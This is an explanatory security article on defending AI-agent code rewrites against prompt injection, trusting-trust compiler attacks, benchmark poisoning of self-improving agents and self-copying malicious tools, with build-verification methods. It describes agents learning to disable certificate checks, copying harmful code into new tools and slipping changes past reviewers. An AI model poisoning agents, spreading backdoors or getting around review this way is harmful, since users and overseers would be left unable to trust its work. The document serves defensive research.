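*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes how to split the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. Suppose the user wants to email someone whose address is in a document. The quarantined model finds the address, and an ordinary program stores it under a label. The privileged model then tells the email tool to use whatever is stored under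 that label, without seeing the address itself. An instruction hidden in the document therefore never reaches the model that has the tools.

In a simpler version, a separate model reads each file and returns only a yes, a no or a number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a search for invoices, in which the only harm a malicious file can do is to be wrongly counted as an invoice. A developer could use the same method to ask whether each file in a library opens a network connection.

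CaMeL, a 2025 system, adds protection for the data. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and an interpreter runs it and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against rules, such as one that forbids sending a confidential document to an unauthorised address. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds a way to check plans before they run, an injected instruction can then change only the value stored in a variable.

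Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks, such as handling email, in which some of the material contains injected instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks and completes a share of the tasks comparable to that of an unprotected agent. CaMeL's developers report 77 per cent for CaMeL and 84 per cent for the unprotected agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which deals with injections that pass from one agent to another, reports that CaMeL was also much more secure than defences such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. The paper predicts that the gap in completed tasks will narrow as models get better at planning.

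These designs also allow proofs of security, which are impossible for a model that merely tends to refuse. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) presents computer-checked results about what the designs guarantee for particular plans. In the plain dual-model pattern, an injection could not add a tool call, but it could make the quarantined model quote the user's private notes in a reply that the plan then sent. CaMeL's tracking blocked that reply whatever the quarantined model did. An attacker who could see the full contents of refused requests could still learn something from them, but showing only which tool the agent had tried to use was harmless.

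The guarantees cover what the agent does, but a rewrite also depends on whether the returned value is safe. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the models doesn't necessarily prevent manipulation of the data, which in a rewrite is the specification. A privileged model can send an email to an address it has never seen, but a writer has to read the specification to write code from it. That specification comes from the reader, so the fixed fields are still needed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise require limits on a quarantined model's output before another model reads it.

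*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* also says the pattern can't handle tasks whose steps are set out in the untrusted data. Building an unfamiliar project is often such a task, because the instructions are in its files. A clean room mostly avoids this problem, since nobody has to build the original. An ordinary program can open the source files and pass them to the reader, and the writer can set up the new project in its own way.

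### The example library in a separated process

Suppose the developer uses a reader agent with no tools and a writer agent that works in an empty folder without access to the original code. The function names come from the developer's own code. The reader fills in a form with the position, size and possible values of each field in the archives. The developer's list covers certificates, signatures and where the library may write.

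The reader sees the notice but can't pass it on, because the reader writes no files and the form has no room for a paragraph. If the reader tries to insert one anyway, the program that checks the form rejects it.

The new version also leaves out the helper file. The reader can't run it, and the writer produces its own unpacking code, which may be slower. If the helper file handles an undocumented compression method, the developer has to give up that feature or study the file in an isolated environment.

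The original library's lax certificate check isn't carried over, because the form has no question about certificates. The new library may then refuse a server that the old one accepted, and the developer may be tempted to turn off certificate checking to get the program working. But the developer would at least know about the risk, which a user of the original might not.

The simple form of the secret value also disappears, because the reader can report that the archive has a certain field but cannot report that one value of it skips the signature check. The disguised form is harder to stop because it is part of the archive's layout. An accurate reader would report a one-byte field, with values from 0 to 255, that sets how many bytes of the fingerprint to compare. A writer that follows this description recreates the backdoor, and may believe that the developer meant the signature check to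 compare only that number of bytes.

A reviewer reading a form of about thirty lines has a reasonable chance of asking why an archive should decide how carefully the library checks it, or why the range starts at 0. The developer can also block the backdoor without noticing it, by requiring the library to compare the whole fingerprint whatever the archive specifies. Any sound description of signature verification includes that rule, so the developer could take it from a public standard.

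The separation can also remove good code. For example, an archive can contain a file whose name points outside the destination folder, so that unpacking it overwrites something elsewhere on the computer. If the original code guards against this, the form won't include that protection, and the writer will add it only if it is on the developer's list or the writer thinks of it independently.

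## Can a compromise copy itself into later software and agents?

Even with a perfect clean room, the developer still relies on an agent to write the new code and on a compiler and other tools to build it. An attacker who has compromised one of these can infect a rewrite whose source is clean. Replacing the infected tool normally solves the problem, but some tools help build their own replacements and can infect them. In a trusting-trust attack, a compromised build tool reinserts the compromise whenever somebody rebuilds the tool from clean source.

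### Thompson's compiler

The name comes from *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the Turing Award lecture by a co-creator of the Unix operating system. In it, Thompson built the attack from two harmless facts about programs.

A program can print its own source code exactly. It usually does this by storing its text inside itself, with a gap where the stored text belongs. It prints the stored text and fills the gap with another copy of that text. The program can contain any amount of extra code, and the copy will include it.

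The other is that a compiler can contain information that has disappeared from its source. The C compiler is written in C, so programmers use an existing compiler binary to compile each new version. Suppose they want C to accept \v as the symbol for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. The existing binary would reject \v in the compiler's own source, so they write 11 there instead, compile the source and install the result. The new binary accepts \v, so they can now replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number no longer appears in the source, but every new compiler still gets it from the binary that compiled it.

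Thompson combined these facts in an attack on login, the Unix program that checks passwords. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled login, it added code to accept an extra password he had chosen. The source of login stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the change.

He therefore made a second change, which took effect when the compiler compiled a compiler. This change added both changes to the new binary, using the self-printing method to reproduce their text. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the binary as the official compiler and deleted both changes from the source. Anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source had to use the infected binary, which produced another infected binary. If they then rebuilt login, it accepted Thompson's password, although neither program's source contained anything suspicious.

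Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, or even a processor's microcode.

Karger and Schell (1974) had described the idea ten years earlier in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, which examined the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. They noted that a backdoor placed directly in a binary is invisible in the source but disappears when someone recompiles the program. An attacker could avoid this by altering the Multics compiler, which was written in the language it compiled, so that the backdoor would survive even recompiling the compiler. They thought this might cost five times as much as a simpler backdoor, still a trivial sum for a foreign agent.

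Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, confirm that their earlier report was the "unknown Air Force document" Thompson credited. They had also planted an ordinary backdoor, disarmed, in the manufacturer's development system, and the manufacturer then delivered the backdoor to the Pentagon. They hinted at it in their report, but nobody found it until about a year after publication.

Thompson's attack needed only 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox (2023) obtained the original files, which date from June 1975, and describes them in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. In a simulated Unix system, Cox installed the infected compiler, rebuilt the compiler and login program from clean source, and could still log in as the administrator with Thompson's password.

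Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs copy the infected compiler. A bug in his code made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed. They eventually broke the copying mechanism, though Thompson says they never found out what it was.

The attack was also fragile, because it found its targets by looking for exact lines in the source of login and the compiler. If each new release had a one-in-ten chance of changing such a line, the attack's chance of surviving ten releases would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An agent that rewrote the compiler from scratch would almost certainly remove those lines and end the infection without anyone noticing.

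Cox says attackers have far easier methods, since hardly anyone checks the code they download. The LiteLLM attackers, for example, only had to upload a malicious package.

### An infected tool in NixOS

*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that doesn't depend on source code. The attack uses strip, a small tool that removes information a finished program can run without, such as function names. Strip routinely modifies other programs but never reads source code.

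They tested the attack on NixOS, a version of Linux built from precise recipes. Its build process starts from a seed of about twenty ready-made programs, including a compiler and strip. The seed programs build new tools from source, and those tools build more, until the final set no longer refers to the seed. Each package build runs strip on the finished programs as a standard final step.

According to Malka and colleagues, a tool can carry this kind of attack if it meets three conditions:

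1. People must trust a ready-made copy of the tool before they build it from source.
2. The old copy must modify the newly built one.
3. The new copy must later do the same job, so that it can modify the copy after it.

Strip meets all three. The researchers replaced the strip in the seed with an infected version and left every recipe and source file unchanged. When the build produced a new strip from clean source, the infected one processed and infected it. The new strip then infected the next one, as well as other programs it processed.

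The researchers used the infected tools to build a complete installer with a graphical desktop. Of the 3,791 programs that they could start from the command line, 3,790 printed a message showing they were infected. The exception was Firefox, whose build recipe turns strip off. The programs were written in several languages, including C, Rust and Go. Every package built successfully, and no functional test failed. These tests run a whole virtual machine and imitate ordinary use, such as installing the system. They missed the added code because it ran first and then started the real program as usual.

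An attacker would still have to get the infected strip into the seed, and the attack may not transfer directly to versions of Linux with a different build process. The prototype was deliberately easy to spot, but a real attacker could infect only new copies of strip for years until the intended target came along.

The researchers found one other NixOS build tool that clearly meets the conditions, patchelf, which changes where finished programs look for their libraries. The ordinary copying commands might also meet them, because a build can use the old copying command to put the new one in place. Compression tools such as xz don't meet them, because they don't normally modify finished programs, so the xz backdoor could not have copied itself into a next version of xz built from clean source. Shai-Hulud, a worm, steals the credentials of JavaScript package maintainers and publishes infected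 versions of their other packages. It spreads quickly, but rebuilding a package from clean source removes it.

For someone replacing untrusted software, the strip attack is worse than Thompson's. Suppose an agent writes a new version of strip in Rust without seeing the old one. If the developer builds it on an infected system, the old strip will process the new one and probably infect it, even though the clean room worked. The prototype checks only whether the program it is running in is named "strip", so the new tool would then infect other programs in the same way.

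Removing any one of the three conditions stops the copying. Helsing's *Trusting trust* describes building the NixOS tools from a 256-byte program that people can check by hand, so that nobody has to trust a prebuilt strip. The developers of the Go programming language always build its compiler with an earlier release. Cox explains that anyone can repeat the whole chain from Go 1.4, which was written in C, so an infected Go binary can't enter it. Comparing two builds can also expose some of these attacks, but not if both builds used the same infected strip.

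### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that edits its own program can pass on a compromise in a similar way. The agent attempts a benchmark, a set of automatically scored tasks, then analyzes its failures and changes its own tools or instructions to do better. The changed version repeats the process. The underlying language model stays the same.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether an attacker who controls only the benchmark can make later versions of an agent write insecure code. They mainly used the same flaw as the open check in the example library. Each of five tasks asked for a function that downloads something over a secure connection, but the test servers presented certificates that no recognised authority had signed, so the only way to pass was to turn off the certificate check. The task descriptions didn't mention this. A clean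 version of the benchmark used valid certificates but was otherwise identical.

The researchers ran the benchmark on three published systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself by writing new tools. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, edits its own instructions after three AI reviewers have considered each change. In Hyperagents, one agent edits the instructions of another. After several rounds of changes, each resulting agent solved ten new tasks three times. These tasks involved public websites with valid certificates, so none needed the insecure code.

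| System and model | Poisoned runs | Insecure solutions in each run | What the agent had added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 | A tool that writes code with the check off |
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 of 30 | Tools it never used on the new tasks |
| Modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 of 30 | Tools that leave the check on by default |
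| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 30 of 30 | An instruction to turn the check off |
| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 30 of 30 | An instruction to turn the check off |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 30 of 30 | An instruction to turn the check off |

In all seven successful runs, the agents wrote insecure code every time. They never did in eight runs with the clean benchmark, so the poison was responsible. Some of the added instructions applied only to servers with unrecognised certificates, but the agents followed them for all servers. They also followed them when the download was a minor part of a larger task, such as installing a package. Even when only the web address showed that the connection should be secure, they turned off the certificate check in 10 to 15 of 15 attempts.

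The failed runs stopped at different points. With gpt-oss-120b, one run produced a tool that turned the check off by default, but the agent did not use the tool on the new tasks and wrote safe code instead. Sonnet 4.5 did not make an unsafe tool. One of its tools looked for the missing certificates, and the other turned the check off only on request. But the same model was compromised under SICA and Hyperagents, so its resistance depended on the system it ran in.

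The attack didn't work on the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Its standing prompt included advice to make general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the agent never made a tool that wrote ready-made code. The system's developers had wanted to stop it from tailoring itself to its benchmark, and the advice seems to have protected it by accident. Roesner and Kohno removed the advice and encouraged the agent to make tools that insert reusable code into its solutions. They acknowledge that an attacker who controlled only the benchmark couldn't have made these changes. The prompts for SICA and Hyperagents had no such advice, and the researchers left them unchanged.

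SICA's review committee didn't help. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three reviewers approved of turning the check off every time and objected only to the change's complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the new instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The reviewers replied only that the guidance should be simpler, and the instruction stayed.

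The researchers then added a reviewer whose only job was to veto insecure changes. It approved the first change, reasoning that the insecure code was only for testing, and the agent then wrote insecure code for half of the new tasks. The reviewer rejected the next version, and all the solutions after that were safe. A reviewer that judges a change partly by its score may therefore approve a change the attacker wants.

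### Why the open check spread and a backdoor didn't

Roesner and Kohno also tried to spread a custom backdoor that made a program return all its records when a request contained the word "export". The backdoor appeared in new, unrelated code after only one of nine runs, in 12 of 30 solutions. Tests that required the backdoor weren't enough to spread it reliably.

A familiar insecure habit, such as turning off certificate checks, spreads more easily. Training data includes many programs that do this, sometimes legitimately, so the model can write the code without help. The agent can also mistake the habit for a general lesson about downloads, whereas the agents mostly treated the "export" rule as a peculiarity of one set of files. And turning off the check doesn't break anything on an ordinary website, so the agent has no reason to stop after later tests.

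Results for other familiar habits were in between. One benchmark encouraged agents to skip the signature check on JSON Web Tokens. In one run on each of the three systems, 43, 15 and 35 of 48 solutions were insecure. Another benchmark encouraged unsafe ways of reading configuration files. These appeared in 30, 9 and 23 of 30 solutions, though the second and third agents used a less dangerous method than the first.

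The failed backdoor runs are less reassuring about rewrites than about new tasks. In two of them, the agent made a tool that searched the existing code for the backdoor and reproduced it only if it was already there. The tool did no harm because the new tasks contained no backdoor, but in a rewrite the agent would be working from code that contained one.

These experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it would. Most combinations of system and model had only one or two runs, and the researchers picked the certificate flaw after trying five kinds of vulnerability. Every task in the benchmark encouraged the same flaw, and nobody knows whether a few poisoned tasks among thousands of honest ones would have the same effect. Sonnet 4.5 dates from late 2025, so newer models may resist better.

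### Getting the contamination out

Removing the poisoned benchmark didn't repair the agents. Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep improving itself on one of four benchmarks. They then counted insecure solutions in the same 30 attempts as before.

| Later benchmark | Modified Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
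| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| CWEval, a general security benchmark, with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean version had no effect because it accepted both safe and unsafe code. CWEval did penalise the flaw, but its added task didn't mention a secure connection. The agents therefore solved the task safely about half the time, without applying the bad instruction, and had little reason to remove that instruction.

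The benchmark designed for this flaw worked much better, but only Hyperagents deleted its bad instruction. SICA limited the instruction to servers with unrecognised certificates. The Darwin Gödel Machine made a safe tool but also kept the unsafe one and sometimes used it. To clean an agent this way, a developer must know what the poison was and roughly what kind of task triggers it.

The contamination persisted because each new version of the agent started with the previous version's files, and nothing gave it a reason to delete the bad ones. It would be easier to remove than the backdoor in Thompson's compiler, which the compiler could reinsert even after someone had restored the clean source. Restoring the agent's original tools and instructions would remove the contamination unless the poisoned benchmark was still in use. The bad instructions were also in plain text, so a person who read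 them would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

Some agents come closer to real self-copying. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) added malicious tools to the libraries of coding agents that write new tools modelled on those already there. An agent could spread a malicious tool without running it. It read the tool as an example, copied the harmful part into a new tool and saved that under a new name in the library, where it would find it in later tasks. Across six models, this happened in 20.3 to 41.8 per cent of 153 tasks. Comments that encouraged copying made the attack stronger, but even without them, one model reproduced the harmful code in 11.1 per cent of tasks.

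Whether such an infection lasts depends on how many new copies each copy leads to, on average, before someone deletes it. If that number is *R*, one malicious tool leads to *R* copies in the next generation and *R*² in the one after. When *R* is below 1, the infection dies out, and the expected total, including the original, is 1/(1 − *R*), or 2 if *R* is 0.5. When *R* is above 1, the number of copies tends to grow, and deleting the originals doesn't stop it. In the EVOMAL experiments, three of the six models continued to produce infected tools after the researchers removed the ones they had planted. A fixed instruction not to copy such patterns reduced the rate to 6.7 per cent of tasks or less, but a developer has to add it.

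### When a rewrite has a successor

An ordinary rewrite gives a compromise no way to copy itself. Suppose an agent reads a library, writes a replacement and stops. Nothing about the agent changes, including its tools, instructions and memory, so it starts the next job as the same agent. The new library might download files or read spreadsheets, but it doesn't help write or build the next library. A backdoor in it can harm everyone who uses it, but users can get rid of the backdoor by removing the library.

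A compromise can outlast the session if the agent can alter something it will use again. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts a fixed agent, whose compromise ends with the session, with one that keeps a bad tool and passes it on to later versions. It cites tests in which agents using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, both now old, made and reused vulnerable tools in over 76 per cent of cases. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about misleading test results, which can affect all of an agent's later work if the agent changes its tools in response to them.

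The same is true of instructions and memory. An agent that can edit its project's instruction file might save "turn off certificate checks to avoid connection errors" as a useful lesson from one rewrite and apply it to the next, without further action by an attacker. Text that tells agents to copy it into new files, like the false licence in Yeung's experiment, can also spread this way.

A rewritten compiler or other build tool could pass a compromise to its next version if the developer uses it to build that version. For that to happen, the agent would have to reproduce or invent something as specific as Thompson's changes, which it is unlikely to do by accident. The greater danger is that the developer builds the new tool with an already infected one.

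Some rewrites that aren't build tools also affect later software. If a developer uses the rewritten example library to download compilers or updates for the agent, an attacker could exploit the open check and the secret value to supply an infected version. Every update would give the attacker a new chance, even though the library wouldn't copy itself.

Later agents may also read the rewrite. Sun and colleagues found that agents imitate flaws in existing code when they write new code, so an insecure default in one file can spread through a project even if every agent is fixed. The flaw won't always spread, because an agent may notice it or have no use for that code. But each agent that copies it adds another example for later agents to follow.

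A compromise could also spread through training, though more slowly. If a developer publishes the rewrite, a company may train a future model on it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can compromise coding agents through poisoned datasets and altered copies of models. Those are deliberate attacks on the training process, so they don't show that one flawed library among millions of public files would have any noticeable effect.

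A developer can block most of these paths by keeping the agent fixed during the rewrite. The agent's program, tools and instruction files should be read-only, and any notes it makes should not carry over to later jobs. If the developer wants to keep an improvement to the agent, a person can review it separately from the rewritten code. That review should also cover any tests the agent used to judge the improvement. This matters to Anthropic's developers because Claude Code now writes much of its own code, though people review it.

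### Which planted faults could spread?

The notice is the only one of the four planted faults designed to copy itself. Making the agent's own files read-only keeps the notice out of the agent's instructions, but not out of the rewritten library.

The disabled certificate check could also spread by accident. Suppose a self-modifying agent judges its own changes by the original library's tests, and those tests connect to a server with an invalid certificate. The tests would then act as a poisoned benchmark, and the agent might learn to turn off certificate checks in every program it writes, including programs unrelated to the example library. An agent that can't modify itself could produce one insecure library using the same tests, but it wouldn't carry the habit into its next job.

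The secret value is much less likely to spread. It depends on one field in one archive format, so an agent would probably treat it as a quirk of that format, as most of the agents did with the "export" backdoor. An attacker who wanted a backdoor to spread would do better to disguise it as a common mistake, such as skipping signature checks whenever they cause an error.

The helper file could start a trusting-trust attack if the agent runs it on the developer's computer. A compiled program with enough access could replace the compiler or the `strip` tool, or edit the agent's instruction file. Even if the agent then wrote a flawless library, left out the helper file and deleted the original, the infected tools would still add a backdoor when the developer built the new code.

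## What can comparing two builds prove?

Comparing two builds can expose tampering only if the tampering affects just one of them. For example, if the helper file has infected a developer's build tools, rebuilding the rewrite on a clean machine should give a different binary. But two builds from the same malicious source will match, and so will two builds made with the same infected tool.

### Rebuilding from the same source

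The comparison is useful only if honest builds match, and many don't. Holger Levsen, who has worked on this problem for the Linux distribution Debian since 2014, identifies timestamps as the main cause, followed by build paths, in *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026). Many tools write the time of the build into the finished file, so repeating the build a minute later gives a different file. Others write in the name of the build folder.

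A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical files. The software's publisher decides which parts of the environment matter, such as the compiler's version, and which files should match. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that many Linux distributions take part in, aims to let several outside parties agree on whether someone has compromised a build.

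Debian records the environment in which it built each package. A program called rebuilderd recreates that environment, builds the package again from source and compares the result with the package Debian distributes. Anyone can run rebuilderd, and Levsen counted five or six installations for Debian. He asked the audience at a Debian conference to set up more, so that nobody has to rely on his results alone.

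Levsen's figures from May 2026 show how often the rebuilt packages matched:

| Debian packages | Matched | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| forky (the next release), for ordinary PCs | 97.2% | 512 |
| forky, packages that suit any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| trixie (the current release), for ordinary PCs | 95.6% | 803 |
| Security updates for trixie, for ordinary PCs | 82.7% | 15 |

A separate set of tests deliberately varies the build conditions to find out what makes packages differ. Reproducible Builds reports that in those tests, 95.4 per cent of forky's packages for PCs came out identical and 3.3 per cent differed. Most of the rest failed to build.

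Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". The software that admits packages to the next release now blocks new packages that it can't reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Levsen adds that packages that were already failing can stay for now and that the team can grant exceptions.

The few per cent of packages that still fail to match matter for security because an attacker's change can go unnoticed among them. If hundreds fail, mostly for harmless reasons such as timestamps, nobody will investigate each one as a possible attack. Once harmless mismatches are rare, a mismatch becomes a useful warning.

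### What a matching rebuild shows

If several people build the same source in the same environment and get the same binary, either none of them tampered with it or they all tampered with it in the same way. If nobody tampered with the binary or the environment, anyone who reads the source is reading the program that users run. A rebuild could have exposed the tampered LiteLLM releases, because their malicious files were missing from the public source. But LiteLLM's packages would have had to be reproducible, and somebody would have had to rebuild them before other people installed them.

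If two builds match, that doesn't show whether the source code is trustworthy. As Levsen puts it, insecure software that builds reproducibly is still insecure. If certificate checks are disabled in the source, they will be disabled in every binary built from it.

The result also depends on what people count as the source. The script that activated the xz backdoor was in the release archive but not in the public repository. Anyone who rebuilt xz from the archive in a targeted environment would have got the same backdoor. Building xz once from the archive and once from the repository would have had a better chance of exposing it. A legitimate archive may contain some generated files that the repository lacks, but the finished library should normally be the same. Both builds would still have had to imitate a package build for one of the targeted Linux systems, because the script did nothing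 elsewhere.

### Diverse double-compiling

An ordinary rebuild can't expose Thompson's attack if everyone uses the infected compiler. Diverse double-compiling avoids this problem by using a second, unrelated compiler. Henry Spencer posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) turned it into a precise procedure and proved under what conditions it works.

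Suppose a developer suspects the compiler binary *c*_A and has its claimed source, *s*_A. Its publisher claims to have made *c*_A by compiling *s*_A with an earlier compiler, the parent. The parent's binary is *c*_P and its source is *s*_P. The developer also has an unrelated, trusted compiler, *c*_T. Let compile(*s*, *c*) be the binary that compiler *c* produces from source *s*. The developer then takes three steps:

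1. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler: *x*₁ = compile(*s*_P, *c*_T).
2. Use the result to compile the suspect's source: *x*₂ = compile(*s*_A, *x*₁).
3. Compare *x*₂ with *c*_A, bit for bit.

Many compilers compile themselves, in which case *s*_P and *s*_A are the same and the developer compiles one source twice.

The method works even though different compilers almost never produce the same binary. *x*₁ and *c*_P will look different, but both implement *s*_P, so they should behave the same. Similarly, two C compilers will turn a program that prints 2 + 2 into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. For compilers, behaving the same means producing the same output, so *x*₁ and *c*_P should produce identical binaries when they compile *s*_A. If *c*_A contains Thompson's additions, *x*₂ won't match it, because no infected compiler was used to make *x*₂.

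Wheeler recommends first checking that compiling *s*_A with *c*_P produces *c*_A. An infected compiler can pass this check, but if the check fails, the developer doesn't yet know exactly how *c*_A was built, and the full comparison will fail too.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Wheeler's main theorem is that if *x*₂ = *c*_A, then *c*_A exactly corresponds to *s*_A. This means that the binary does what its source specifies, with nothing added, missing or changed. The proof needs two assumptions:

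- The trusted compiler *c*_T translates *s*_P accurately.
- Any accurate translation of *s*_P is a compiler that translates *s*_A accurately.

The first assumption implies that *x*₁ accurately translates *s*_P. The second then implies that *x*₁ accurately translates *s*_A, so *x*₂ exactly corresponds to *s*_A. If *c*_A is identical to *x*₂, it also corresponds to *s*_A. A theorem-proving program found the formal version of this proof, and a separate program checked every step.

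"Trusted" here means only that *c*_T translates *s*_P correctly. It can be slow and full of bugs, and can even insert backdoors into other programs. The developer must also be able to trust the machines that run the test, the program that compares the files, and the way they obtained those files.

The assumption about *s*_P is easy to overlook. An attacker could add malicious code to the source of one compiler release and remove it from the next. The later release's binary would still be infected, because the earlier release compiled it. If the developer uses the earlier release's source as *s*_P, *x*₁ will contain the malicious code and infect *x*₂, so the comparison will pass. The developer therefore has to read *s*_P and *s*_A, or one of them and every difference between the two.

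The main theorem would be of little use if honest compilers failed the test. Wheeler therefore also proved that *x*₂ always equals *c*_A under these conditions:

- *c*_T translates *s*_P accurately.
- The parent binary *c*_P exactly corresponds to *s*_P.
- *c*_A really is the result of compiling *s*_A with *c*_P.
- A compiler built from *s*_P gives the same output every time it compiles *s*_A, on every machine involved.

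The condition on *c*_P holds if some still earlier compiler made it by translating *s*_P accurately.

If the two builds differ, at least one of these four conditions is false, but the mismatch alone doesn't identify which one. The cause might be an attack, a bug in *c*_T, a timestamp or a wrong build setting. The builds can differ even if *c*_A does exactly what its source specifies, for example if somebody has added unused bytes to the end of the file.

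A match doesn't show that the compiler is harmless either, because the source may call for something the user would reject. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015. In 2016, people discovered that, after an update, its compiler was quietly adding telemetry, code that reports on a program's use, to the programs it compiled. If that behaviour was in the compiler's source, the test would have passed. Wheeler claims only that a match lets people review the source instead of the binary, which is far easier.

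Wheeler argues that comparing builds from two compilers is safer than using one trusted compiler for everything, which would move the whole risk to that compiler. With the comparison, an attacker has to compromise both. The defender can also pick the second compiler after the attack, so the attacker can't know which one to target. The comparison would still miss an accidental bug that made both compilers mistranslate the source in the same way. Wheeler thinks this is rare in mature compilers, whose tests usually require them to compile themselves correctly.

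### Tests on tcc, Lisp and GCC

Wheeler tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger GCC as the trusted compiler. At first the binaries didn't match, and it took a lot of work to find the two causes, neither of them malicious. tcc mishandled a conversion between number sizes, so a copy of tcc compiled by tcc produced longer forms of some instructions than a copy compiled by GCC. tcc also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without setting the last two bytes, which held arbitrary values. After Wheeler worked around both problems, the binaries matched.

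Wheeler tested diverse double-compiling against a real attack using two Lisp compilers by Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. The corrupted compiler could reproduce itself from the clean source, so it passed the self-test that compiler developers commonly use. Diverse double-compiling produced a binary that matched the correct compiler and differed from the corrupted one. The difference contained code that looked for a login program, which no legitimate compiler should do.

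The largest test used the C compiler from GCC 3.0.4, with Intel's compiler as the trusted one. Wheeler had wanted to check a GCC binary released by the Linux distribution Fedora, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it built the file, so he made a new binary for the test. The binaries didn't match at first, partly because GCC writes the name of a build folder into its own binary. The harder problem was that GCC's build process reused an old copy of a support library it was supposed to recompile at each stage, so the finished compiler was a mixture of two compilers' work. After Wheeler corrected the process, the binaries were identical.

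These tests show that the method can handle a large compiler and expose a planted attack. But explaining the mismatches in the two C compilers, all of which were innocent, took far longer than running the comparison. Intel's compiler also couldn't easily compile several newer versions of GCC, so even a widely used alternative may not be good enough.

### The same infected tool on both sides

Malka and colleagues point out that their infected strip tool, which adds its code after the compiler has finished, can go undetected by both kinds of comparison. An ordinary rebuild recreates the recorded environment, including the infected strip, and so produces the same binary. Diverse double-compiling replaces the compiler, but if both builds end by running the infected strip, the tool adds the same code to both *x*₂ and *c*_A.

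Malka and colleagues' attack, which uses an infected strip, doesn't contradict Wheeler's theorem, because the theorem assumes that nothing in the test process tampers with the result. Wheeler had already warned that attackers could hide in the tools around a compiler, and suggested treating all of those tools, or even the whole operating system, as part of the compiler under test. The developer would then rebuild everything on a separate, trusted machine, and the infected strip would cause a mismatch. But this wider test needs a trustworthy substitute for every tool that touches the binary, and in the GCC test Wheeler left out the assembler, the linker and similar tools to save effort. Malka and colleagues are therefore right about the method as people are likely to use it.

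### Starting from almost nothing

Bootstrappable builds reduce the number of ready-made binaries that people have to trust. They start with a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte. That program builds a simple tool from readable source, that tool builds a more capable one, and so on up to a modern compiler and the tools around it.

The Linux distribution GNU Guix has reduced its starting binary to a few hundred bytes this way, whereas NixOS starts with about twenty ready-made programs. Because Guix builds strip from source with tools that were also built from source, an attacker can't insert a ready-made infected copy at the start. Camlboot does something similar for the programming language OCaml. It stacks several simple implementations, then checks the result with diverse compilation.

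The chain is only as trustworthy as its source code, and there is much more source code than there are bytes in the starting program. Users also have to trust the processor and operating system that run the first steps. But people can read source code, and they need to check the chain only once for everyone who uses it. A developer rewriting a small library doesn't have to repeat this work, because they can build the library on a system whose tools other people have already built from such a chain.

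### Checking a binary with prime numbers

Silva and Pereira (2025), in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, propose comparing a binary with its source directly, so that no second compiler is needed. They use a method that the logician Kurt Gödel invented for turning formulas into numbers. Each symbol has a code, and each position in the formula has a prime number: 2 for the first position, 3 for the second, 5 for the third. If the symbol in position *i* has the code *e*_i and the position has the prime *p*_i, the whole formula becomes

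*G* = *p*₁^*e*₁ × *p*₂^*e*₂ × … × *p*_n^*e*_n.

If the codes for *a*, + and *b* are 4, 3 and 7, then *a* + *b* becomes 2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷, or 33,750,000. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from the number, and changing the formula changes the number.

Silva and Pereira's compiler, Charon, calculates one number from the source and another from the low-level code it produces. For example, a command to return from a function has the code 19 in both calculations, although it takes two low-level instructions. Silva and Pereira sketch proofs that the two numbers match for every program Charon compiles, and that different low-level programs never have the same number. If an infected compiler added an instruction, the numbers would no longer match.

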